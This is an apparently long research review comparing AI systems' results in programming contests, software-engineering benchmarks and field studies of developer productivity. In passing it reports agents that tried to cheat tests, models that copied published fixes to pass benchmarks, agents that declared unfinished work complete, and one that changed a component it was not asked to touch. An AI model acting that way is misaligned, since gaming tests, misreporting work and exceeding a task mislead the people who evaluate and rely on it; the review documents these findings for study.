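The method gained less on the 2025 ICPC problems, where Ultra-CC improved from 9.0 problems solved to 9.6 and stopped improving after the second round. Ficek and colleagues suggest that a bare acceptance or rejection gives the model less information than subtask scores do. That is plausible, but the two or three remaining problems may instead have been too hard for the model.

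### GrandCode and training during a contest

Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *GrandCode*, trained their system during the contest itself. They built it on Qwen 3.5, an open-weight model. A small model proposes a fact about the problem, such as a formula for part of the answer, and the system tests that fact against a brute-force program on small inputs. If the fact passes, the system adds it to the prompt of the main model, which writes the solution. A third model condenses long reasoning, and a fourth writes inputs meant to make candidate programs fail.

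On hard problems, GrandCode continues reinforcement learning on that one problem during the contest. A candidate program gets no reward if its outputs differ from those of the brute-force program on small inputs. If they match, the reward increases with the candidate's speed relative to brute force. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward over all attempts, but a contestant needs only one good program. GrandCode therefore ranks the attempts and weights the one in place j in proportion to e^(−λj). With λ = 0, all attempts count equally. With λ = 2 and many attempts, the best receives about 86% of the weight and the second best about 12%.

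This training depends on how closely the system's own tests match the hidden ones. Li and colleagues checked the tests on 50 Codeforces problems by submitting programs that had passed them. The real judge accepted 42 when the programs had passed only the basic tests. Inputs designed to break the programs raised this to 48, and the last two needed feedback from rejected submissions. On a separate set of 100 problems, the base model solved 64, the fully trained system solved 81, and training on individual problems at test time raised the total to 85.

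GrandCode finished first against human contestants in three live Codeforces rounds in March 2026. The combined round on 28 March is the strongest evidence, because the other two were Division 2 rounds, which Codeforces intends for lower-rated users. The team reported the results itself and entered under ordinary account names, even though Codeforces has policies against AI-generated content. It first submitted solutions separately as they became ready, and later entered the full set from one account. Li and colleagues concede that their scores may omit some penalties for wrong attempts, but consider the effect small because no problem took more than four.

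Two papers from 2026, *GrandCode* and *Solvita*, credit an elaborate harness with the final gain needed to reach the top of the Codeforces scale. Based on simulations of twelve past rounds, *Solvita* estimates ratings of 2700 to 2850 for three models working alone and at least 3000 for the same models inside a loop that tests and revises their programs. The paper describes the rounds as later than the models' training data, but the round numbers (952 to 963) suggest that they took place in 2024, so the training data may include some of the solutions.

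### Results in live contests

AI systems have taken part in major contests under conditions that varied a good deal.

| Contest | System | Result | Kind of system |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI 2024 | OpenAI's o1-ioi | 213 of 600 points, 49th percentile | Specialised |
| AtCoder finals, heuristic, July 2025 | OpenAI model | Second | Reasoning model, details undisclosed |
| IOI 2025 | OpenAI system | Gold level, sixth place against the human field | Not trained for this contest, according to OpenAI |
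| ICPC World Finals, September 2025 | OpenAI system | 12 of 12 problems | General-purpose models |
| ICPC World Finals, September 2025 | Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 10 of 12 problems | "Advanced version" of a general-purpose model |
| AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058 | Sakana AI's ALE-Agent | First, ahead of 804 people | General-purpose models in a specialised harness |
| Three Codeforces rounds, March 2026 | GrandCode | First in each | Specialised |
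| AtCoder finals, July 2026 | OpenAI system | First in both divisions | Model comparable to GPT-5.6 in a small harness |
| IOI 2026, August | NVIDIA's Ultra-CC | 535.4 points; best human 498.27 | Specialised |

The Decoder reports that OpenAI would have placed sixth among the 330 contestants at the 2025 IOI, a year after o1-ioi finished around the middle.

At the ICPC finals in September 2025, the AI systems followed ICPC rules under supervision but didn't officially compete against the university teams, according to VentureBeat's *Google and OpenAI's coding wins at university competition show enterprise AI* (2025). OpenAI's system received the same PDF and the same five hours as the students. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) reports that the system sent its programs to an official judge.

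According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Willison (2025), GPT-5 and an experimental reasoning model both wrote solutions, and the experimental model chose which to submit. The first submission was correct on eleven problems, and the hardest took nine submissions. The best human team solved eleven. The models could compile and run code but had no internet access. Google's system worked remotely and started ten minutes after the students. It solved ten problems in a combined 677 minutes, which would have placed second among the university teams, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

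The AtCoder finals provide the clearest year-on-year comparison, because OpenAI entered both years against twelve of the world's strongest contestants. In 2025 its model led the heuristic final for most of the ten hours before the Polish programmer Psyho overtook it. OpenAI's models weren't yet good enough for the algorithm division, according to Understanding AI. In 2026 the organisers picked a heuristic problem they expected to favour people, but OpenAI's system still won easily. Psyho guessed that human contestants would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, though he stressed how uncertain this was.

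In the 2026 algorithm final, OpenAI's system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the best human. It solved three in under an hour, but problem D took about three hours and problem E took longer. Borys Minaiev, an OpenAI researcher and former ICPC champion, said that D and E were much harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen, and that the system couldn't have solved most of the five problems six months earlier. Psyho noticed that earlier systems either found a solution quickly or got nowhere, whereas this one could keep working on a problem for hours and eventually solve it.

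Aliyeva reports that ALE-Agent's win in the four-hour heuristic contest cost Sakana AI about $1,300, mostly in fees for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The agent began submitting only after two hours and was nearly tied with a top human contestant until the final stage.

NVIDIA ran its system during the 2026 IOI, before the organisers released the problems to the public. The team adapted Ultra-CC and GenCorrect for the event, fine-tuning the model on solutions from GLM-5.2, a stronger open-weight model, and running it at lower numerical precision. This lowered its single-attempt score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8% of the available points but made it 3.7 times as fast, so it could write many more programs in the time allowed. In the fifth round, the system wrote 1,000 programs per problem instead of 200 and used generated tests to choose the last ten. It finished 37.1 points ahead of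 the overall winner, Xu Qiwen of China (named in People's Daily, *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad*, 2026).

### Hard problems and memorised techniques

In June 2025, there was still good evidence that the best models fell well short of elite contestants. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng et al., 2025) collected 584 problems from sources such as Codeforces, the ICPC and the IOI, each taken before solutions appeared online. It classed a problem as hard if its difficulty rating was above 3000, which means a contestant rated 3000 has less than an even chance of solving it. Every model tested scored 0% on the hard problems with a single attempt and no external tools. The best, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, solved 53.5% of the medium problems and 83.1% of the easy ones.

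The benchmark's olympiad medalists also found that models did well on problems that called for a standard data structure or a familiar kind of derivation. Most of the models' ratings fell below 1500 on problems that depend on noticing something specific to the problem. In one of these, Alice and Bob take turns painting over pairs of neighbouring red and blue cells, and the program must work out who wins. The player with more cells of their own colour always wins. If the numbers are equal, only the lengths of the alternating stretches matter, and their values eventually repeat every 34 cells. A contestant who notices this can write the program in about twenty lines.

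This supports a common objection, that the systems apply memorised techniques and can't find new ideas. But another paper from the same month, *Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025), found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini-high could reach medal level on past IOI and ICPC problems. The two findings are compatible because a contestant can win a medal without solving the hardest problems, and the IOI gives partial credit. Past contests are weaker evidence than new ones, since a model may have seen the solutions in training.

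Scores have risen sharply since then. Ficek and colleagues report that GLM-5.2 solves 83.8% of LiveCodeBench Pro in one attempt, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 78.2%. These figures combine all difficulty levels, so we can't tell from them how much of the hard tier the models now solve. Li and colleagues tested three leading general-purpose models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on their own set of 100 problems, and each solved seven or eight of the twenty hardest. They defined difficulty differently, so this is only a rough sign of progress, but the 2025 result of zero clearly no longer describes the best systems.

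The objection about memory is still partly true, since a system can reuse known techniques on a new problem. Human contestants also spend years learning techniques, so this hardly counts against the machine's result as a contest performance. The stronger claim, that models can only solve problems of a familiar type, is much harder to defend after July 2026, when OpenAI's system solved two problems that none of the twelve human finalists solved, in a contest known for problems that need a lot of thought and little code. A detailed study of its solutions, like the one the medalists made of earlier failures, could show how much they relied on new ideas.

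### Computing power, supervision and undisclosed methods

NVIDIA's system used up to 760 GB300 processors at the 2026 IOI, while each human contestant had one computer. If no problem ended early, it wrote 1,800 programs per problem (4 × 200 + 1,000), or 10,800 in all. On the 2025 problems, a version of the model generated about 84,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt. At that length, the whole run would have produced about 900 million tokens. Ficek and colleagues say the comparison with human contestants is equal in time and submissions but not in resources.

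The computing power doesn't make the programs any less correct, and the IOI's 50-submission limit kept the system from submitting programs blindly until one passed. But with a single attempt at its faster, lower-precision setting, the model earned only about half the available points on the 2025 IOI, so the result doesn't show that it writes a winning program whenever asked. Matching its contest-winning performance on other work will take many attempts and a reliable way to choose among them.

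The compute needed to reach a given score may also fall quickly. Nano-CC uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, yet with GenCorrect it passed the 2025 gold threshold.

Nobody from the IOI supervised NVIDIA's run, and the score has no official status. NVIDIA plans to release the trained model and the code for running it, which would let others repeat the test on the same problems. After the contest, the team also ran its standard version of GenCorrect five times, with scores averaging 521.72 and ranging from 495.0 to 545.8. The live result was therefore fairly typical, although the lowest score was below Xu Qiwen's. OpenAI's AtCoder wins also support the claim that AI can beat the best human contestants. They took place in a public match at the finals, where the organisers gave OpenAI's models two "humanity surrenders" awards, but OpenAI also sponsored the event.

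The lack of detail about OpenAI's methods is a more serious problem for anyone interested in software engineering. Samadi and colleagues point out that OpenAI disclosed neither its method nor its computing budget for the 2025 IOI. For the ICPC and AtCoder, the only public information is brief statements from employees. Minaiev described the AtCoder system as a model with a small harness to increase test-time compute, the computation used while answering. He did not give the number of attempts or the cost.

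OpenAI's statement that it trained no model specifically for the ICPC is also consistent with extensive contest training. A company could train a general-purpose model on thousands of old contest problems without preparing it for any one event. The model would still be general-purpose, because it could also write essays and repair software, but its contest scores would partly reflect direct practice, to a degree outsiders can't determine.

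Among published systems, specialised ones still had an advantage in the spring of 2026. On Li and colleagues' 100 problems, the three leading general-purpose models solved between 72% and 75% on their own, while the full GrandCode system solved 85%. By July, OpenAI could win the AtCoder finals with a model comparable to one it was about to sell and, by its own account, only a small harness.

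## Benchmarks built from real repositories

The general-purpose models behind the latest contest wins have also been tested on software engineering benchmarks, most of which are built from real codebases. On the best known of these benchmarks, the top score rose from about 2% to more than 90% in under three years, although many of its tests turned out to be faulty. Newer benchmarks use longer tasks, and the best models still fail at the longest ones most of the time.

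### How a merged fix becomes a test

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from about 90,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python projects. They selected merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests, then ran the new tests on the code just before and after each fix. A pull request became a task only if at least one test failed before the fix and passed after it. This left 2,294 tasks, or about 2.5% of the original pull requests.

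For the Astropy issue, a model receives the user's report and the old code, and it returns a patch without seeing the tests. The patch succeeds only if it passes all the new test cases for nested models and all the older tests. The median task has 51 older tests.

The codebases average 438,000 lines, but the human fixes edit only about 33 lines in one or two files, so a model has to find the right place before it can repair anything. The first models tested couldn't explore the code, so a search program chose files for them by matching words. In almost half the tasks, it found none of the files that the human fix had changed. The best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks with the files chosen by search. When Jimenez and colleagues gave it the right files, it solved 4.8%, and when they showed it only the code around the fix in those files, it solved 5.9%. Finding the right place was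 therefore an obstacle, but Claude 2 still failed most of the tasks when it was shown where to look.

SWE-bench is about as closed as a programming contest in two respects. It leaves out review and maintenance, and it includes only issues with a fix that a maintainer accepted, so a model never has to decide that an issue report is mistaken.

SWE-bench lacks the complete problem statement that makes a contest fair. Contest setters write the statement and the tests together. In SWE-bench, a user wrote the issue, and a contributor later wrote tests for one particular solution, perhaps after a long discussion that the model doesn't see. The tests are as strict as a contest's, even when the issue is vague.

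### From 2% to more than 90%

OpenAI tried to repair this mismatch in 2024. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) reports that the reviewers flagged 38.3% of the sampled tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject a valid solution. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the Verified set in 2024. The best score reached 74.9% around August 2025 and 80.9% by February 2026. CodeSOTA, a site that tracks published scores, lists Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9% in April 2026, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at 80.8% and several other models just below Opus.

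These scores aren't strictly comparable. Claude 2 was tested on the full benchmark, while GPT-4o and its successors were tested on the cleaner subset. Later systems could also search the code and run programs. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that developers left out tasks that wouldn't run on their machines, so GPT-5's score covers 477 tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's covers 489. Counting the 23 tasks missing from a 477-task run as failures would lower a score of 75% to about 71.5%. That difference matters when two models are a few points apart, but it can't explain much of a rise from 33% to more than 80%.

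### OpenAI's two audits

By early 2026, progress on the Verified set had slowed, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required one specific implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for behaviour that was not in the task description.

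One task came from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user had asked for its diagrams to show type information. The contributor who added this wrote a helper function, `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. In another task, from the mathematics library SymPy, the original pull request fixed three separate faults. The tests check all three, but the description given to the model mentions only one.

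The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because o3 had trouble with them. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the 500. If those tasks were impossible, no model could score above about 84%. If Claude Mythos Preview's 93.9% covers all 500 tasks, it failed only about 30, so it must have passed at least 50 that the auditors considered close to impossible. It may have guessed what the tests required, or its training data may have included the fixes.

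OpenAI found signs of such exposure in other models. One task from Django, a web framework, has tests that require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description doesn't specify. GPT-5.2 mentioned the parameter in its reasoning and recalled roughly which release had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, while a second model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answers. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task's description and fix when given only the task's identification number. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from an Astropy patch word for word.

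OpenAI concluded that gains on the Verified set no longer reflected meaningful improvement at real software development, and it stopped reporting the scores. The evidence supports only the weaker conclusion that each of these models had seen some of the tasks. The probes don't establish how many tasks the models had seen or how much this raised their scores.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which uses larger changes from a wider range of projects. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew that recommendation as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them as suspicious. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, and panels of five engineers judged 249 to be broken. Both reviews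 covered only the flagged tasks, so any broken tasks that the filter missed would add to the total.

Tests that are too strict lower scores by rejecting good work, while weak tests raise them by accepting incomplete work. The engineers considered weak tests the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark. Models could also look up answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied fixes from the projects' own histories.

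Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, describes an attempt by the coding-tool company Cursor to measure this copying. In Cursor's analysis, Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the published fix in 63% of the tasks it solved. When Cursor blocked access to the fixes, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Tasks with a retrieved fix had made up about 55 points of the original score, but blocking access lowered the score by only 14, which suggests that the model could solve most of those tasks unaided. This account is second-hand, and Cursor has a competing model. If the figures are right, the published scores were too high, but the model still had considerable skill.

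### Longer tasks with purpose-written tests

Several newer benchmarks avoid old fixes. Datacurve released DeepSWE (unrelated to a coding agent with almost the same name) in May 2026. Its 113 tasks call for new features in 91 existing repositories. According to Epoch AI, Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never contributed the solutions to the projects, which makes it much less likely that a model saw them in training. Agents work without internet access, and hand-written tests check what the program does without requiring a particular implementation. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) reports that the reference solutions add 668 lines on average, so these tasks are much larger than the typical SWE-bench repair.

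VentureBeat reports that GPT-5.5 led at the benchmark's launch with 70%, sixteen points ahead of the next model. Datacurve revised the grading in June. LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1* ranks Meta's Muse Wonder first on the revised version with 79.0%, an October result that Meta reported itself.

Terminal-Bench gives an agent a command line and a working environment, then checks the final state of that environment. Its tasks extend beyond repository work to areas such as hardware design, security and data analysis. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.4% on the older version 2.1 in September 2026, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*. Version 3.0, from July, is much harder. On it, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34.4%, Claude Fable 5 scored 33.8% and the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 5.1%, according to Terminal-Bench.

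Version 4.0 followed in August. The Terminal-Bench team repaired 19 tasks, removed eight and set an eight-hour limit on every task. Two of the removed tasks had become too easy, as all the latest models solved them every time. The remaining 66 tasks carried over, so the version 3.0 scores are a rough guide to the difficulty of 4.0, although the repairs and the new time limit may have changed the scores. Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model that solves about two-thirds of version 2.1, solved none of the 66 when Mehta and colleagues tested it.

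*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has the longest single tasks of these benchmarks. The team estimates that each of its 20 tasks would take a human expert between 40 and 400 hours. In one, the agent rewrites Kubernetes, a large system for running programs across many computers, in a different programming language, and about 3,600 tests check the result. In another, it builds a copy of the messaging service Slack, and a second AI agent clicks through the interface to check that it works. Agents had between two and ten hours per task. The team tested 13 combinations of model and harness, with models including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and gave each combination five attempts at every task. No combination succeeded in more than 30% of its attempts.

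All of these benchmarks grade one finished piece of work, whereas Zeng and colleagues tested whether agents can keep building on their own code. Each of their 69 tasks is a chain of 5 to 15 requests, with two to four hours allowed for each. The agent starts each step with the code it left from the previous one, and it solves the task only if it passes every step. In one chain, the agent writes an interpreter for the Lua programming language and then updates it for successive versions of the language.

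Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 56.8% of the steps but completing only 18.5% of the chains. GPT-6 Astra passed 36.7% of the steps and completed 6.9% of the chains. Of the 69 tasks, 38 were never completed by any of the nine models.

Long chains are hard to complete even for an agent that usually succeeds. An agent that passes each step with probability p, independently of the others, completes n steps with probability p^n. To complete eight steps half the time, it would need to pass each one about 92% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of steps, so if its steps were independent, it would complete eight only about 1% of the time. It completed them much more often, so its successes must cluster in certain tasks. Across all models, agents passed 70.2% of steps that followed a success, but only 14.1% of those that followed a failure.

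Early mistakes probably cause some of these later failures, but some tasks are also harder than others throughout. Separating the two explanations would require starting each step from correct code, which Zeng and colleagues leave for future work.

### Contest and repository results side by side

The table pairs contest results with software engineering results for the same model or for models of the same generation.

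| Model or generation | Contest result | Software engineering result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Codeforces rating of 808 in simulated contests, 11th percentile (published 2025) | 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified (2024) |
| o3 | Rating of 2724 for an early version, 99.8th percentile (published 2025) | Solved 72.4% of SWE-bench Verified consistently (published 2026) |
| GPT-5 generation | All 12 ICPC problems, with help from an experimental model (September 2025) | 74.9% of SWE-bench Verified, the best score by any model (about August 2025) |
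| Claude Opus 4.6 | Between 72% and 75% of 100 contest problems (spring 2026) | 80.8% of SWE-bench Verified (April 2026) |
| GLM-5.2 | 83.8% of LiveCodeBench Pro (2026) | 5.1% of Terminal-Bench 3.0 (July 2026) |
| GPT-5.6 generation | First in both divisions of the AtCoder finals (July 2026) | 34.4% of Terminal-Bench 3.0 (July 2026) |

The difference between the two columns is a very poor measure of any gap in ability. By that measure, GLM-5.2 seems far better at contests than at engineering, while Claude Opus 4.6 seems slightly better at engineering, but most of that contrast comes from the choice of benchmark. The same model, Claude Fable 5, scored 83.8% on one version of Terminal-Bench and 33.8% on the next.

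Benchmark builders choose tasks that current models fail and discard tasks that have become easy, so a new benchmark tends to start with low scores however good the models are. Contest setters choose problems that separate human contestants, and a rating or rank measures performance against those people. First place can mean a perfect score or a narrow win with several problems unsolved. AI systems in contests may also write thousands of programs and submit the best, while most repository scores come from one attempt at each task.

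Scores are safer to compare when they come from the same test. Between 2024 and early 2026, both repository and contest results improved. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from a third to about four-fifths, while OpenAI's systems went from the bottom of the Codeforces field to solving every problem at the ICPC finals.

### Which repository tasks remain hard

AI models now score so high on repository fixes of a few dozen lines that faulty tests and leaked answers obscure the remaining differences. The claim that AI is superhuman at contests but weak on repositories is therefore out of date for small repairs. It is also mostly wrong for well-specified features of several hundred lines, if the reported 79% on DeepSWE is right. It is more accurate for projects that would take an expert a week or more and for long chains of requests, which even the best models usually fail to finish.

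Calling an agent's results weak requires a standard of comparison, however, and these benchmarks have no human contestants. SWE-Marathon gives an agent at most ten hours for work that should take a person at least 40. A human engineer with the same limit would probably fail almost every task. An engineer with several weeks would presumably finish many of them. Employers care about how agents compare with that second engineer, but nobody has made this comparison for SWE-Marathon.

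More time might not help the agents much, at least on chains of requests. Only 12% of the failed steps that Zeng and colleagues examined came within five minutes of the time limit. In 52% of the failed steps, the agent reported the work was complete and mentioned no problems. In another 26%, it listed failing checks or missing features but stopped anyway, typically with about an hour left. Desai and colleagues found a higher share of timeouts, 31.4% of the failures they classified. Their tasks were much larger for the time allowed, and they didn't tell the agents the time limit.

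Difficulty depends on more than length. Across the nine models that Zeng and colleagues tested, agents solved 15.0% of the tasks where they had to speed up a correct library, but only 2.9% of those where they had to make a program follow successive versions of a standard. The first kind resembles a heuristic contest, because the output is fixed and speed is measured. In the second kind, the agent has to change some behaviour at every step and preserve the rest. But agents also had to build these programs from scratch, and the first step could be very large. The reference solution for the first version of a PHP interpreter has about 37,000 lines. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of changing requirements.

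### Failures that contests rarely test

Mehta and colleagues examined 83 failed attempts by Kimi K2.7 Code on DeepSWE. Most of the programs largely worked, and the median failure passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. In the cases the team read closely, one or two requirements were missing or wrong. They found that the model usually failed for reasons like these rather than because it couldn't find a good enough algorithm, which is the ability contests test directly.

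One task listed 20 requirements for a web framework. The eighteenth was to add two functions to a particular object. Kimi wrote both functions but put them outside the object, so all 16 tests that checked for them on the object failed. The other 121 tests passed. Contest problems also contain details that are easy to miss, but they rarely include 20 separate requirements for fitting a program into someone else's code.

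Models also fail by breaking existing behaviour. In one task, the model had to stop a website's pages from shifting as they loaded, without changing anything visible. It did this partly by deleting two components it was supposed to keep. Such damage was less common than failing to meet requirements, since 84% of the failed attempts on DeepSWE broke none of the tests of existing behaviour. A contest program can't fail this way, because it starts from an empty file.

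Narrow tests miss both kinds of error. One task required default values in a small programming language to work for both named and unnamed functions. Kimi handled only unnamed functions and tested only those, so its own tests all passed.

These cases have some limits as evidence. Kimi is well behind the strongest models, and the team read only tasks that Kimi could solve after further training, which favours errors that were easy to correct. Surge AI, where the team works, also built the tasks for that training.

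Even the strongest models make similar mistakes. In one attempt, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a program to lay out web pages that passed every public test but got the size of some elements wrong. Only two public tests covered those elements, compared with 22 hidden tests. In a migration task, GPT-6 Astra upgraded a component it hadn't been asked to change, and two web requests then went to the wrong place. Another agent made the same upgrade but noticed the difference when it compared the result with the original application, and reversed the upgrade.

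We don't know what share of failures is algorithmic. Desai and colleagues put 41.6% of the failures they classified under "implementation failure", which covers any submitted code that doesn't work, whether the method was bad or a detail was missing. In another 15.4%, the agent tried to cheat the tests. Nearly all the failures showed inadequate checking, but a language model made these classifications, and a better test could have caught almost any wrong program before submission.

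Successful agents often checked their work against something they hadn't written. For a task on encrypted connections, Claude Opus 5.5 set up an established test suite and fixed the errors it revealed, while Gemini 4 Argon, in a failed attempt, tested only against one existing program. OpenAI's o3 does something similar in contests when it compares a fast solution with a slow, simple one. A model can usually write that slow program from the contest problem statement alone, but in a repository it may first have to find a trustworthy reference, such as the old version of the program or an official test suite, and work out which old behaviour should stay.

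## Field studies of AI in working codebases

Even benchmarks built from real repositories usually grade code with a test suite. In ordinary work, developers decide when a task is finished, maintainers decide whether to merge the code, and users decide whether they want the result. Studies that measure AI's effect at these points have reported results from a 19% slowdown to nearly three times as much coding activity.

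### METR's trial and its follow-up

Early experiments used tasks almost as narrowly defined as contest problems. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers were given test cases and had to write a small web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. Those with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code, were 56% faster.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested AI on real work. The team belongs to METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers listed issues they wanted to resolve in large open-source projects, to which they had contributed for five years on average. For each of 246 tasks, a simulated coin flip determined whether the developer could use AI. Those who could mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude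 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The outcome was the change in completion time:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

The developers expected AI to reduce their task times by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had reduced them by 20%. Measured task times were actually 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

The team defined each task before randomly assigning it, so AI couldn't appear to raise productivity just by producing longer code or splitting one job into several. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and said it lacked unwritten knowledge about the project. They also knew the code extremely well, which left AI less room to help. The result applies to a small group, one kind of project and models that are now well out of date.

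METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers who returned from the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the 47 new developers (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI had no effect on task time.

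METR considers even these estimates unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants withheld tasks they didn't want to do without it. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time on four of them but makes no difference to the rest. AI saves four hours out of 20, or 20%. If the developer withholds those four tasks, the experiment measures no saving. METR therefore thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant in the first trial describes holding back important or daunting tasks, so withheld tasks may have affected that result as well.

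An independent reanalysis by TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found some support for this explanation. It estimated a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. By contrast, the median respondent to a METR (2026) survey claimed to work three times as fast with AI. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier overestimates, reported the smallest gains in the value of their work.

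### Would maintainers merge the patches?

METR (2026) also examined how maintainers review submitted code. Four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the latest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the main comparison, METR used the maintainers' decisions on patches that had passed the benchmark's tests and counted patches that had failed as rejected.

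The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. METR used this figure to adjust for disagreement between reviewers. If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score would be 34/68, or 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores were still about 24 percentage points lower than their test scores, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half the patches that passed the tests.

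Many of the rejected patches were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the issue, despite passing the tests. Overly strict tests seemed to be a smaller problem in this sample. Maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one. OpenAI's audit had found many overly strict tests, but OpenAI had deliberately chosen tasks that a model kept failing.

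The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after review. METR therefore doesn't interpret the gap as a limit on what the models can do. The maintainers worked without the projects' usual automatic checks, and METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the AI patches. The gap seemed to widen over time, but that trend largely disappeared when METR included only models that were the best available at their release. Models from 2026 might do better.

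Small fixes are also easier. The human patches in this sample changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in an earlier METR review of 18 tasks. In preliminary work on projects from the first trial, Becker and colleagues found that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got the main function right but left out documentation or tests.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

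In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company paid for unlimited use of Cursor and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

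| Measure | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with written comments from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The first row shows a 2.09-fold increase, but AI may not have caused all of it. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, using colleagues' output in the same month to account for company-wide changes. Output rose by about 12% on adoption and kept rising with use. Their main estimate for April 2026 is a gain of 0.38 on a logarithmic scale, or e^0.38 ≈ 1.46 times the earlier output. Two stricter methods gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the usual 5% level. Developers chose when to adopt AI and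 how much to use it, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

The median pull request grew, and features and bug fixes increased faster than the total, which suggests that developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet a pull request target. The larger changes could still include unnecessarily long code. The gain was 44% in repositories created since 2022 and only 12% in older ones, where it wasn't statistically significant. This fits the slowdown METR found on mature projects, though the newer repositories also used more modern technology. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 during the study, but the logs don't show who used which model, so the study couldn't separate the effect of better models from that of more practice.

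The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and the merge rate fell only a little. This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but much weaker evidence that quality held up, because people were checking less of the code. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, and much of the extra human review consisted of approvals without comment. The study has no data on outages, and code that is hard to maintain may take years to cause trouble.

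Open-source data show a less uniform decline in review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in AI research repositories, people consistently reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no signs of AI use. The rate for pull requests with such signs was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the data by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific users caused most of it.

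### From commits to software that people use

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured AI's effect closer to the point where software reaches users. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub between 2022 and 2026. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, because many current developers who appeared not to use AI might have been using it privately.

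The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that complete tasks on their own. The tools included GitHub Copilot, Claude and Codex, but the study doesn't isolate the effect of individual models.

| Measure | Level after adoption, relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
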